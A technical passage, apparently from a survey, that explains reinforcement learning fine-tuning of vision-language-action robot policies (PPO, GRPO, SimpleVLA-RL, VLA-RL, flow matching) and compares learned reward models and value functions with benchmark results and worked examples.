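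PPO usually gets $\hat A_t$ from a critic, through a formula called generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for slightly less. Each $\delta_t$ measures the change in the critic's estimate over one step, plus any reward received during that step. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so that the critic's estimate is roughly the chance of success. If a grasp raises the estimate from 0.60 to 0.75, then $\delta_t$ is +0.15 (ignoring the discount). The setting $\lambda$ controls how much later steps count towards the grasp's advantage. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is +0.15. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the estimate before the grasp,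 which is +0.40 if the attempt succeeds and −0.60 if it fails.

The choice of $\lambda$ also decides whether the policy learns to pursue what the critic values. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the score. A baseline $b(o)$ that doesn't depend on the action has no effect on the average gradient:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\, b(o) = b(o)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid o) = 0,$$

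because the probabilities always add up to 1. A critic that tracked the size of the orange patch in the shirt example would make this kind of training noisier, but it would not, on average, teach the policy to shrink the patch. At $\lambda = 0$ it would, because any action that shrinks the patch raises the next estimate. (The cancellation is exact for the basic policy gradient, and clipping disturbs it somewhat.)

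In practice, $\lambda$ is often close to 1. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a report from the Qwen team on a VLA policy for many kinds of robot, uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. With these values, in a rollout of eight action chunks, the first chunk's advantage gives the final success reward a weight of 0.65 and the critic's seven later estimates a combined weight of 0.29. Recap relies on its critic much more during fine-tuning, using it to estimate all rewards beyond the next second.

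The critic can share most of its network with the policy. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, attached a small value network to OpenVLA, so that the policy and critic shared almost all their weights. Training with a separate, full-sized critic network produced similar rewards but was 35% slower and used 83% more memory. *Qwen-VLA* also describes a critic that takes the policy's internal representations as input, but training that critic does not change them.

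### GRPO replaces the critic with a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) runs the policy $G$ times from the same starting scene and compares the scores. If rollout $i$ has the total reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success therefore gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Because of the division, rare results count for more:

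| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

The rest of the objective resembles PPO's:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|\tau_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

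Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for step $t$ of rollout $i$, and $|\tau_i|$ is the rollout's length. The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one SFT produced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The advantage $\hat A_i$ has no time index, so every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the robot drops a can, picks it up again and succeeds, GRPO makes the drop more likely along with the other actions. This error averages out only over many groups, because drops are more common in failed rollouts than in successful ones. With a good critic, the drop could get a negative advantage the first time it happened.

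### SimpleVLA-RL: a success check and no critic

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used a version of GRPO to train OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks. The official OpenVLA-OFT always computes the same chunk for a given observation, so GRPO can't sample different actions from it. They therefore restored the token output and repeated the supervised fine-tuning. The reward is 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise.

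They changed GRPO in four ways, mainly to make the policy try more varied behaviour:

- They use only groups with mixed outcomes. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, the program discards the group and samples another.
- They widen the clip range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.8–1.28. A good action with a probability of 10% can now rise to 12.8% in one update.
- They sample actions at a temperature of 1.6 instead of 1.0, which flattens the probabilities. If the policy gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, it now tries the second about 20% of the time.
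- They remove the KL penalty. This saves the memory that the reference policy would take up, and it lets the policy move further from what it learned by imitation.

Li and colleagues tested the first three changes separately on LIBERO-Long, and each one improved the results by 10 to 15%. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one robot arm, and LIBERO-Long contains its longest tasks. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two arms. The main results, as success rates in percent, were:

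| Test | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 40 tasks, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0 | 99.1 |
| LIBERO, 40 tasks, one demonstration per task | 48.9 | 96.9 |
| LIBERO-Long only, one demonstration per task | 17.3 | 91.7 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 38.3 | 68.8 |
| Real robots, 4 tasks | 17.5 | 38.5 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 5 tasks, no demonstrations | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning with one demonstration per task produced a better policy than SFT with fifty. But it needed a simulator of each task and a program that could recognise success, which are hard to build for a job like folding laundry.

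The policies tested on real robots were trained only in simulation, and their improvement carried over to physical hardware unevenly. Over 50 attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 38% to 70% for stacking bowls and from 30% to 60% for ringing a bell, but reached only 10% for placing a cup and 14% for picking up a bottle.

The zeros in the last row follow from the GRPO formula. A policy that never succeeds never produces a group with mixed outcomes, so it has nothing to learn from. The problem eases gradually as the success rate rises. On a task of picking up two bottles, SFT on 100 demonstrations gave a success rate of 1.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 4.3%. SFT on 1,000 demonstrations gave 29.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 68.3%. If rollouts succeed independently at the SFT rates, about 9% of the weaker policy's groups of eight have mixed outcomes,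 compared with about 94% of the stronger policy's.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a better starting policy led to a better final policy on all five tasks. The average gain was also larger, at 22.2 points after 1,000 demonstrations compared with 18.1 after 100, but three of the tasks improved more from the weaker start. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that a better starting policy leads to larger improvements.

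### VLA-RL: a critic and a learned reward

In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the original OpenVLA on the same 40 LIBERO tasks, using PPO with a full critic network. They also used a learned "robotic process reward model", which gives feedback on steps during a rollout as well as on the result.

Nobody labeled the reward model's training data by hand. Lu and colleagues took successful rollouts and split them wherever the gripper opened or closed by a large amount, since that often marks the end of a sub-task. Within each piece, they looked for moments when the gripper's movement through space slowed almost to a stop, and they gave a positive label to the actions leading up to those moments. They then fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict the labelled action tokens. During reinforcement learning this model stays fixed, and its output is added to the simulator's success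 reward at every step:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{success}} + r_t^{\text{process}} .$$

The reward model therefore learned from a pattern in how successful robots move, not from the state of the task. A robot matches the labelling rule whether it pauses over the right bowl or the wrong one, although the model also receives the image and the instruction and may have learned to tell the two cases apart. Lu and colleagues report that the model's reward correlates strongly with actual success, but acknowledge that the rule may miss what matters in more dexterous tasks.

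The average success rate on LIBERO rose from 76.5% to 81.0%, after 48 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, they also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Success on LIBERO-Spatial (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA after SFT | 84.7 |
| Full VLA-RL | 90.2 |
| Without the process reward model | 85.8 |
| Without critic warm-up | 80.0 |
| With a learning rate ten times higher | 0.2 |

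Without the process reward, PPO improved on SFT by only about one point. This suggests most of the benefit depended on the learned reward, but each figure comes from 500 attempts, so a gap of 4.4 points is about twice the sampling error. The warm-up trains the critic alone for a few iterations before the policy changes. Without it, the final policy was worse than the initial one, so a bad critic can seriously harm the policy early in training.

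Li and colleagues reached 99.1% on the same benchmark with GRPO, but their policy started at 91.0% and the two projects differed in many other ways, so these results don't show that PPO is worse. Liu and colleagues compared the algorithms directly on a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it in a container. PPO consistently did better than GRPO, which struggled to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's advantage estimates become unstable because each action changes the scene for the actions that follow. But they ran each experiment only twice, and their version of GRPO apparently lacked SimpleVLA-RL's filter for mixed groups. Researchers still use both algorithms, and Sun and colleagues tested their software with each.

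### Why flow matching makes this harder

PPO and GRPO both need the ratio $\rho_t$, which depends on the probability of the action the robot took. Flow matching makes this probability hard to compute. Only the initial noise is random, so calculating the probability requires tracking how each subsequent step stretches or compresses the space of possible chunks. For chunks with hundreds of numbers, this is too slow to repeat at every update.

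*π_RL* (2025) introduced two ways around the problem. The first, Flow-SDE, adds a little random noise at every step from noise to action. If $x_k$ is the partly formed chunk after $k$ steps, the next one comes from a normal distribution:

$$x_{k+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_k, o),\; s^2 I\big), \qquad \log p(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, o) = -\frac{\lVert x_{k+1} - \mu_\theta(x_k, o)\rVert^2}{2s^2} + \text{const}.$$

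The mean $\mu_\theta$ is the network's usual update, with a correction for the added noise, and $s$ sets the amount of noise. This formula is quick to evaluate. The algorithm stores each $x_k$ during the rollout, then recalculates the mean with the new weights during training and compares each step's probability under the old and new weights. In effect, this treats each small step as a separate action within the larger sequence of robot actions. The second method, Flow-Noise, trains an extra network to set the amount of noise.

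More noise makes the ratio less sensitive to updates, but it also makes the robot's movements less precise. Suppose $s = 0.1$, and one number in the chunk came out 0.05 above its mean. If an update moves the mean 0.02 toward it, the ratio for that number is $e^{0.08}$, or about 1.08, well within PPO's limits. But in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), each chunk has 35 numbers (five time steps of seven numbers each). If all 35 moved this way, the combined ratio would be $e^{2.8}$, or about 16.

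The noise also makes the policy that is rewarded in training slightly different from the one that later runs without noise. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise* avoids this mismatch by keeping the noise on in all its evaluations, because its policy is meant to keep learning. *Qwen-VLA* uses the same kind of conversion and saves computation by calculating the ratio at only one randomly chosen step between noise and action.

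### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than SFT?

Liu and colleagues trained OpenVLA with SFT and with PPO on the same pick-and-place task. They varied the tables, objects and positions during training, then tested the policies on new ones. In some tests, they also moved the object while the robot was reaching for it. PPO did much better than SFT when positions or movements changed, moderately better with new objects and instructions, and about the same when only the appearance of the scene changed.

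Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found that the original comparison had been a little unfair to SFT. Liu and colleagues had trained their SFT policy on 16,000 demonstrations for 60,000 steps. Poyarkov and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations, stopped after 7,500 steps, and got a better policy. In the original results, the average success rate in new conditions was about 75% for PPO and 55% for SFT. In the repeat, it was 77% and 62%:

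| Test conditions | SFT (%) | PPO, 2 million steps (%) | PPO with a KL penalty, 1 million steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 82 | 92 | 93 |
| Changed positions and movements | 46 | 82 | 79 |
| Changed objects and instructions | 60 | 75 | 76 |
| Changed appearance | 74 | 76 | 76 |

The largest difference is in changed positions and movements, where compounding error should hurt an imitator most.

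The last column also qualifies the case for dropping the KL penalty, as SimpleVLA-RL did. Poyarkov and colleagues penalised PPO for moving away from the SFT policy early in training, then gradually removed the penalty. This gave almost the same results as PPO without the penalty, with half the practice. After one million steps, PPO without the penalty had reached only 64% in new conditions. Staying close to the SFT policy at first evidently didn't stop PPO from improving on it, at least in this set-up.

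Li and colleagues tested generalisation to different tasks by training on nine LIBERO tasks and measuring success on a tenth. As SFT continued, success on the held-out task usually fell, often to zero, whereas reinforcement learning raised it, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%. However, both methods started from the policy trained on one demonstration of each task, apparently including the held-out one. The result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves and strengthens existing skills that further SFT would erase, but weaker evidence that the policy can learn an entirely new task this way.

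A more recent result was less favourable. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) applied π_RL's PPO training to π0.5 on LIBERO, with rewards for success on the usual instructions and scenes. The paper's Swap and Task tests measure how well a policy copes with conditions that differ from its training. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary policy stayed within 4 points of its starting score on every Swap and Task test. These scores should have risen if the reward had given the policy a more general grasp of its instructions.

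*Qwen-VLA* applies this kind of training to a larger model, which combines a vision-language model of about 4 billion parameters with an action network of 1.15 billion. After pre-training and SFT, the policy is trained with PPO in 128 parallel copies of the SimplerEnv simulator. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no learned reward model. Success in SimplerEnv rose from 70.8% to 73.7%, while scores on the other benchmarks changed by less than one point in either direction. SFT had added much more, for example 15.6 points on a set of simulated kitchen tasks. *Qwen-VLA* describes the small changes elsewhere as mild positive transfer, but most are small enough to be chance. They do show that training in one simulator didn't noticeably damage the policy's other skills.

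Reinforcement learning therefore seems to generalise better than SFT mainly across the physical variations the robot meets in practice. The evidence that it helps a policy understand new instructions is mixed.

### What there is to inspect without a critic

GRPO doesn't estimate a value for each moment within a rollout. The closest equivalent is the average score of a group of rollouts, which estimates the chance of success from one starting scene. An engineer therefore can't use GRPO to find when an attempt started to go wrong, although Recap's critic in principle allows this. The success check is the only explicit objective the engineer can inspect.

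The success check is the specified reward itself, so unlike a critic, it can't be a bad estimate of that reward, and in a simulator it is a program that people can read. But it covers only the result. When a task requires a can to end up next to a pot, a policy that lifts the can and one that pushes it there get the same score, and some of Li and colleagues' policies did learn to push. Training also favours things the check doesn't measure. The GRPO formula divides by the length of each rollout, so each action in a quick success counts for more than each action in a slow one, even though the reward doesn't depend on speed.

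## Where does the reward come from, and can people read it?

In simulation, a program can check for success because the simulator holds the exact position of every object. A robot in a real kitchen has only camera images and its own joint readings, so the reward there usually comes from a person watching or from a reward model trained to judge the images. A few methods predict an action's outcome with another learned network and then score the prediction.

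People can read a written rule or a program and work out what it will reward before any robot moves. They can only query a learned model, by giving it a video and an instruction and looking at the score it returns. Even if the model scores a hundred videos sensibly, it may still make a mistake on the next one.

### Human labels

The label is often very simple. In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VLA policies to pack phones and fold laundry on real robots, with a reward that depended on one outcome label per episode. The criteria behind such a label can be much more detailed. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the criteria used to evaluate policies on four laboratory tasks. In one, the robot has to open a refrigerator, put a beaker of liquid inside and close the door within 100 seconds. Dropping the beaker counts as a failure, even if the robot picks it up again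 and finishes in time. In another, the robot may try several times to insert a test tube into a rack, but dropping a tube also counts as a failure.

The policy's instruction for the refrigerator task does not mention the time limit or the drops, so an engineer who wants to know what counts as success has to read the raters' criteria.

Written criteria still require some judgment. The beaker must stand "stably" in the refrigerator, and two raters might disagree about one that rests against the wall. Engineers can measure how often raters disagree by giving them the same videos. The larger practical problem is that someone has to watch every rollout, so many researchers want to automate the reward.

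### A success condition in code

As a made-up example, a simulator might give a reward of 1 for "put the can next to the pot" when all of these conditions hold, and 0 otherwise:

- The centres of the can and the pot are less than 20 cm apart horizontally.
- The can is within 15 degrees of upright.
- The bottom of the can is within 1 cm of the table.
- The gripper is open.

Like the success check in SimpleVLA-RL, this rule accepts a can that the robot has pushed into place. It limits the distance between the two objects but doesn't fix the position of either, so the robot could also move the pot to the can. The can may end up on any side of the pot, and the robot loses no reward for knocking over a glass on the way. If the program checks the conditions at every step and stops at the first success, a can that is still sliding past the pot could count.

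A reader can find all of these gaps without running a policy. They are also easy to close, for example by requiring the pot to stay within 2 cm of where it started. But a reader can't tell from the text which gaps, if any, a policy will find.

The rule is this easy to read only because the simulator supplies exact positions. On a real robot, a learned network that people can't read would probably have to estimate those positions from images. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes hand-written rewards for real robots as brittle and says that people tune them through extensive trial and error.

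### Steps to completion as a reward

The number of steps left in a demonstration is a measure of progress that nobody has to label by hand. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained one network, built on a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to predict both the demonstrator's next action and this number. If a demonstration reached its goal 40 steps after a certain frame, the target for that frame is 40.

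The network outputs a probability for each number of steps. The average, $d(o,g)$, is the expected number of steps from observation $o$ to goal $g$. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the network provides the reward, which is the reduction in this distance:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g).$$

If a movement lowers the estimate from 60 steps to 58, the reward is +2. If the robot then drops the part and the estimate rises to 90, the reward is −32. The frozen copy also detects success by checking whether $d(o,g)$ has fallen below a small threshold.

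Without discounting, the rewards in a rollout add up to the first estimate minus the last, because the estimates in between cancel. A robot that keeps dropping a part and picking it up again therefore gains nothing overall.

This reward model is also a value function. With Recap's cost of −1 per step but no failure penalty, the value function of the demonstrators' policy, $\mu$, is $V^{\mu}(o,g) = -d(o,g)$, and the reward is the change in $V^{\mu}$ from one step to the next. Ghasemipour and colleagues use a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, which makes the return

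$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,V^{\mu}(o_{i+1},g)\; -\; V^{\mu}(o_t,g).$$

The last term is a baseline, so it doesn't change the average policy gradient. The first term is a weighted average of later values. In a long rollout, about 65% of the weight falls on the next ten steps. So training favours actions that soon lead to situations from which the demonstrators would finish quickly.

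The robot may not be able to finish quickly from situations where a skilled operator could. If the gripper holds a peg at an awkward angle, the operator might need only 20 steps to insert it, while the policy fails almost every time. Like Recap's, the estimate can also become outdated as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues point out that it may underrate a recovery that the current policy has learned but that isn't in the old data.

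On LanguageTable, where a robot arm pushes blocks around a table, practice with this method equal to 10% of the original robot time raised the success rate from 45% to 75%. Eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. Ghasemipour and colleagues plot the predictions during a two-armed insertion task. The expected number of steps rises when the robot drops the peg, and it stays high while the robot holds the peg at an angle that won't fit. In another rollout, the predicted distribution widens as soon as a socket begins to slip, although the slip is barely visible in one camera. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the plots are evidence that the network can respond to such details, but not of how often it does.

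### Judging progress from video

Other methods use a vision-language model to judge how far a task has progressed. Generative Value Learning (GVL; Ma et al., 2024) does this without training on robot data. It gives the model the instruction and a set of frames from the video in random order, and the model estimates a completion percentage for each frame. Putting the estimates in chronological order gives a progress curve. For a shirt-folding video, the flat shirt might get 0%, a shirt with one folded sleeve 30% and the finished fold 100%. GVL shuffles the frames because a model that receives them in order can produce rising numbers without examining them.

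*TOPReward* (2026) also uses an untrained model. It prompts the model to judge whether the video completes the task, then uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" instead of requesting a number.

VLAC (vision-language-action-critic, 2025) uses a single network to output robot actions and to predict the change in progress between two moments. That change serves as the reward, which is negative when the robot undoes work. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLAC's training data consist of about 300,000 human and robot trajectories. Zhai and colleagues have since built a related model, VLAC-CUT, which doesn't control a robot. It divides rollouts into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, so that the policy can imitate only the useful ones. VLAC-CUT's score for a situation also depends on how the robot got there and what is likely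 to follow, so they describe it as closer to a value function for the current policy than to a general reward.

All trained models of this kind need examples of failure, and most robot datasets consist largely of successes. Researchers have found several ways to manufacture failures:

- ReWiND plays part of a successful video backwards and trains a small network to predict falling progress during the reversed part.
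- RoboReward keeps the video and changes the instruction. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, the same video becomes a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf". It also cuts successful videos short.
- Robometer learns from pairs of videos which one does the task better, so it can use real failures without knowing how much progress each one made.

Reversed videos are a poor substitute for real mistakes. They can be physically implausible, as Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. A cup that slips from a gripper falls and rolls away, but a reversed video of a lift looks like a hand setting the cup down gently.

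The labels for successful videos have a weakness too. Robometer's target for frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames is $t/T$. If the demonstrator hesitates for the first half of the video, the label reaches 50% before any progress on the task. A network trained on such labels may learn to estimate elapsed time.

Wang and colleagues avoid some of this by marking where each stage of a task begins and ends, and which frames contain errors. Their progress target rises steadily within a stage. During an error of $L$ frames, it falls on each frame by

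$$\beta = \min\!\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it was rising before the error and $v$ is the progress at that point. Suppose progress is 0.50 and rising by 0.001 per frame. An error of 60 frames then lowers it to 0.44, and one of 120 frames lowers it to 0.38. The cost of an error thus depends on how long it lasts and not on how serious it is. That is a reasonable convention, and people can read it and argue about it. They can't read what a network trained on these labels has learned from them.

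### Rewards for imagined futures

A world model is a network that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot took a certain action. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WISE*, use one to score actions that the robot never carries out. At important moments, such as just before contact with an object, the policy proposes several action chunks. The world model generates a short video of what would follow from each chunk, and a reward model gives every frame $j$ a progress score $p_j$, a confidence $c_j$ and a completion score $q_j$. The reward for the imagined rollout is

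$$R = \sum_j c_j\,[p_j - p_{j-1}]_0^{\delta} \;-\; \alpha\sum_j [p_{j-1} - p_j]_0^{\delta} \;+\; \beta \max_j q_j ,$$

where the brackets limit each change to between 0 and $\delta$. The first sum rewards progress, weighted by confidence. The second penalises setbacks, and the last term rewards the frame that looks most complete. A doubtful gain therefore counts for less, while a doubtful loss counts in full. Training then compares the rewards within the group, as GRPO does.

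The results depended heavily on the exact reward formula. On three simulated tasks, training with the full reward raised π0's average success rate from 57.8% to 68.3%. Training with only the progress score or only the completion score gave 57.3%, which was no improvement.

People can read the formula, but its inputs come from two learned networks. An action can get a high reward because the world model predicts that a grasp will hold when it would really slip, or because the reward model scores an accurate prediction incorrectly. To reduce these errors, the method simulates each candidate twice and discards groups in which the two sets of rewards differ too much. This catches random errors, but if the world model makes the same mistake both times, the rewards will agree and the mistake will go undetected.

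### How accurate are the learned models?

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called RoboRewardBench from 2,831 episodes on 14 types of robot. They tested 22 models, giving each one the instruction and video from an episode and asking for a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They then measured each model's average distance from the correct score. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

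The paper's own RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, 0.67, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.69 and GPT-5 with 0.81. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, trained specifically for robotics, had an average error of 0.91. Errors varied widely between datasets: the best model's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

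The labels may have favoured GPT-5 mini, because it helped write the altered instructions and check the scores, and the person who verified each test example could see its reasoning. However, it also beat GPT-5 on the 1,000 episodes whose scores originally came from human evaluators, so the labelling process probably doesn't explain its whole lead over GPT-5.

Liang and colleagues used 976 new videos from three institutions. Their first measure is the correlation between a model's progress estimates and elapsed time in successful videos. Their second measure, Kendall's τ, tests whether the final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. It equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are right if there are no ties. (RoboReward has only five possible scores, so it will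 often produce ties, which count as neither right nor wrong and hold its τ down.)

Zhai and colleagues tested models on 3,515 videos, including many in which the robot makes a mistake and recovers. The table shows some results from both benchmarks. The last column gives average precision, which measures how well a model picks out the moments when progress fell.

| Model | Correlation with time (Liang) | Ranking of attempts, τ (Liang) | Final state judged correctly, % (Zhai) | Finding setbacks, % (Zhai) |
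|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, shuffled frames | 0.21 | 0.19 | 51.9 | 9.1 |
| *TOPReward* | 0.40 | 0.13 | 61.9 | 10.2 |
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 | – | – |
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 | – | – |
| RoboReward (8B for Liang) | 0.88 | 0.47 | 41.3 | 15.0 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 24.8 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, frames in order | – | – | 86.7 | 22.0 |
| VLAC-CUT | – | – | 84.3 | 39.5 |

(For GVL, Liang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, and the figures from Zhai and colleagues are for GPT-5.5.)

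A high correlation with time is weak evidence that a model can recognise failure. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on progress labels alone, the correlation was 0.93, but τ was only 0.31. Adding comparisons between videos, including real failures, doubled τ and left the correlation almost unchanged. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that a benchmark containing only successful, steadily advancing demonstrations can't separate progress from elapsed time.

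The figures for judging the final state are also less impressive than they look. Zhai and colleagues' scores imply that 17 or 18% of their videos end in failure, so a model that always answered "success" would be right about 82% of the time. Gemini's 86.7% is only slightly better. VLAC-CUT is less accurate overall but considerably better at recognising failures.

Setbacks, where a reward model's output should show that the robot has made things worse, are the hardest part. Several models score around 10%, which is probably close to what a random ranking would achieve, because progress rises in most of the transitions. Even VLAC-CUT reaches only 39.5%.

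Showing GPT-5.5 the frames in order instead of shuffled cut its average error from 25.2 to 12.4 points. The improvement was almost as large on videos with mistakes and recoveries, so the order apparently provides information about motion as well as a shortcut.

In all three projects, the new model came first on the benchmark its own developers had built. VLAC-CUT had a further advantage because its training labels were made under the same scheme as the test labels. Robometer is clearly ahead of RoboReward in Liang and colleagues' results but behind it in Zhai and colleagues' results. Relying on any one of these rankings for a new robot or task would be unwise.

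Errors of this size do affect what a policy learns. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm with three different sources of reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Human | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

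In a similar experiment, Liang and colleagues raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer, but only to 55% with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### Asking a model to describe what happened

A vision-language model can also produce text, which people might read for its reasons, but that text can misreport or leave out what happened. Lee and colleagues tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on a rollout in which the robot missed the handle of a drawer and the drawer stayed shut. The model gave it 5 out of 5. Asked to describe the video in detail, the model correctly identified the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but wrongly described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling the box back. In a second rollout the drawer did open, but the model gave it 2 out of 5, and its description stopped when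 the gripper was in front of the handle.

The descriptions are useful for finding errors. They suggest that the model had a reasonable idea of what opening a drawer means but misjudged what the robot had done. However, they came from a separate query after the scoring, so the descriptions and scores may not have come from the same process. Correcting a sentence in a description also leaves the scores unchanged, whereas deleting a line from the can-and-pot rule changes the reward predictably.

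## What does a learned value function represent?

A critic predicts how well a particular policy will do from the current state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines the critic as an approximation of the state value under the policy being trained. The prediction depends on both what is rewarded and how capable the policy is, and a single number isn't enough to separate the two.

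Suppose a successful fold costs 100 steps and a failure counts as −1,000 in total. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the value of the flat shirt at the start is

$$V = -100\,p - 1000\,(1-p).$$

This is −90 − 100 = −190 at 90% success and −99 − 10 = −109 at 99%. The reward and the shirt on the table are the same, but the value has risen by 81 because the policy has improved.

The value can also stay the same when the reward changes. If engineers set the reward for failure to −1,900 and the policy now succeeds 95% of the time, the value is again −95 − 95 = −190. Recap's distribution over returns would distinguish a 10% risk of failure from a slow but certain success, but it doesn't show what people counted as a failure.

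### Which policy the forecast describes

Recap's critic estimates the value of the mixed behavior of people and successive robot policies. Yang and colleagues point out that such a mixture may not match any policy that someone could run. For example, an old version of the policy may have started an attempt that a person finished by remote control.

This can make the critic too optimistic. Suppose a phone often gets stuck at an angle in its box. The robot alone recovers 40% of the time, an operator recovers 95% of the time, and operators took over in 70% of the recorded cases, so the success rate in the data is 78.5%. With the rewards above, a critic that fits the data perfectly gives the stuck phone a value of about −294, but the correct value for the robot acting alone is −640. Operators can easily account for this much of the data. When Yang and colleagues trained a robot to sort phone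 accessories into their places, human interventions made up 81.2% of the frames at first and 6.0% by the end.

The forecast can also be poor because training usually has only one attempt from each exact situation. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the true value is the success rate over many fresh attempts from that situation. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that critics trained on single outcomes can give values that are too similar throughout an attempt, partly because every moment in it has the same final result as its target. If a robot critic had this flaw, its value would hardly change after a bad grasp. The evidence comes from language models and a small artificial decision problem. The finding may not fully apply to Recap, whose targets count the remaining steps and so differ from moment to moment.

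Time limits cause a separate problem, because a half-folded shirt is a good sign with 150 seconds left and a very bad one with 5. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes that the critic's input may include the remaining time for this reason. Amin and colleagues list camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction as inputs to Recap's critic, but not the remaining time. If the listed inputs are identical in both cases, the critic gives the two shirts the same value.

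### Shaping changes the values but not the best policy

Engineers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up learning, which is known as reward shaping. A poorly chosen reward can encourage the wrong behavior. If the robot earned 10 points every time it folded a sleeve, it could collect points by folding and unfolding the same sleeve all day.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The engineer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which gives every state $s$ a number, and adds this reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

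$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Folding the sleeve now earns points, but unfolding it loses them again. Whatever potential the engineer picks, the best policy stays the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, any other change may alter the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. (The converse assumes a condition on how states can follow one another, which later work relaxed, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.)

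Shaping does change the critic. The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole rollout, so if the potential is zero once the task is over, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The same holds from any later state, so shaping lowers each state's value by that state's potential.

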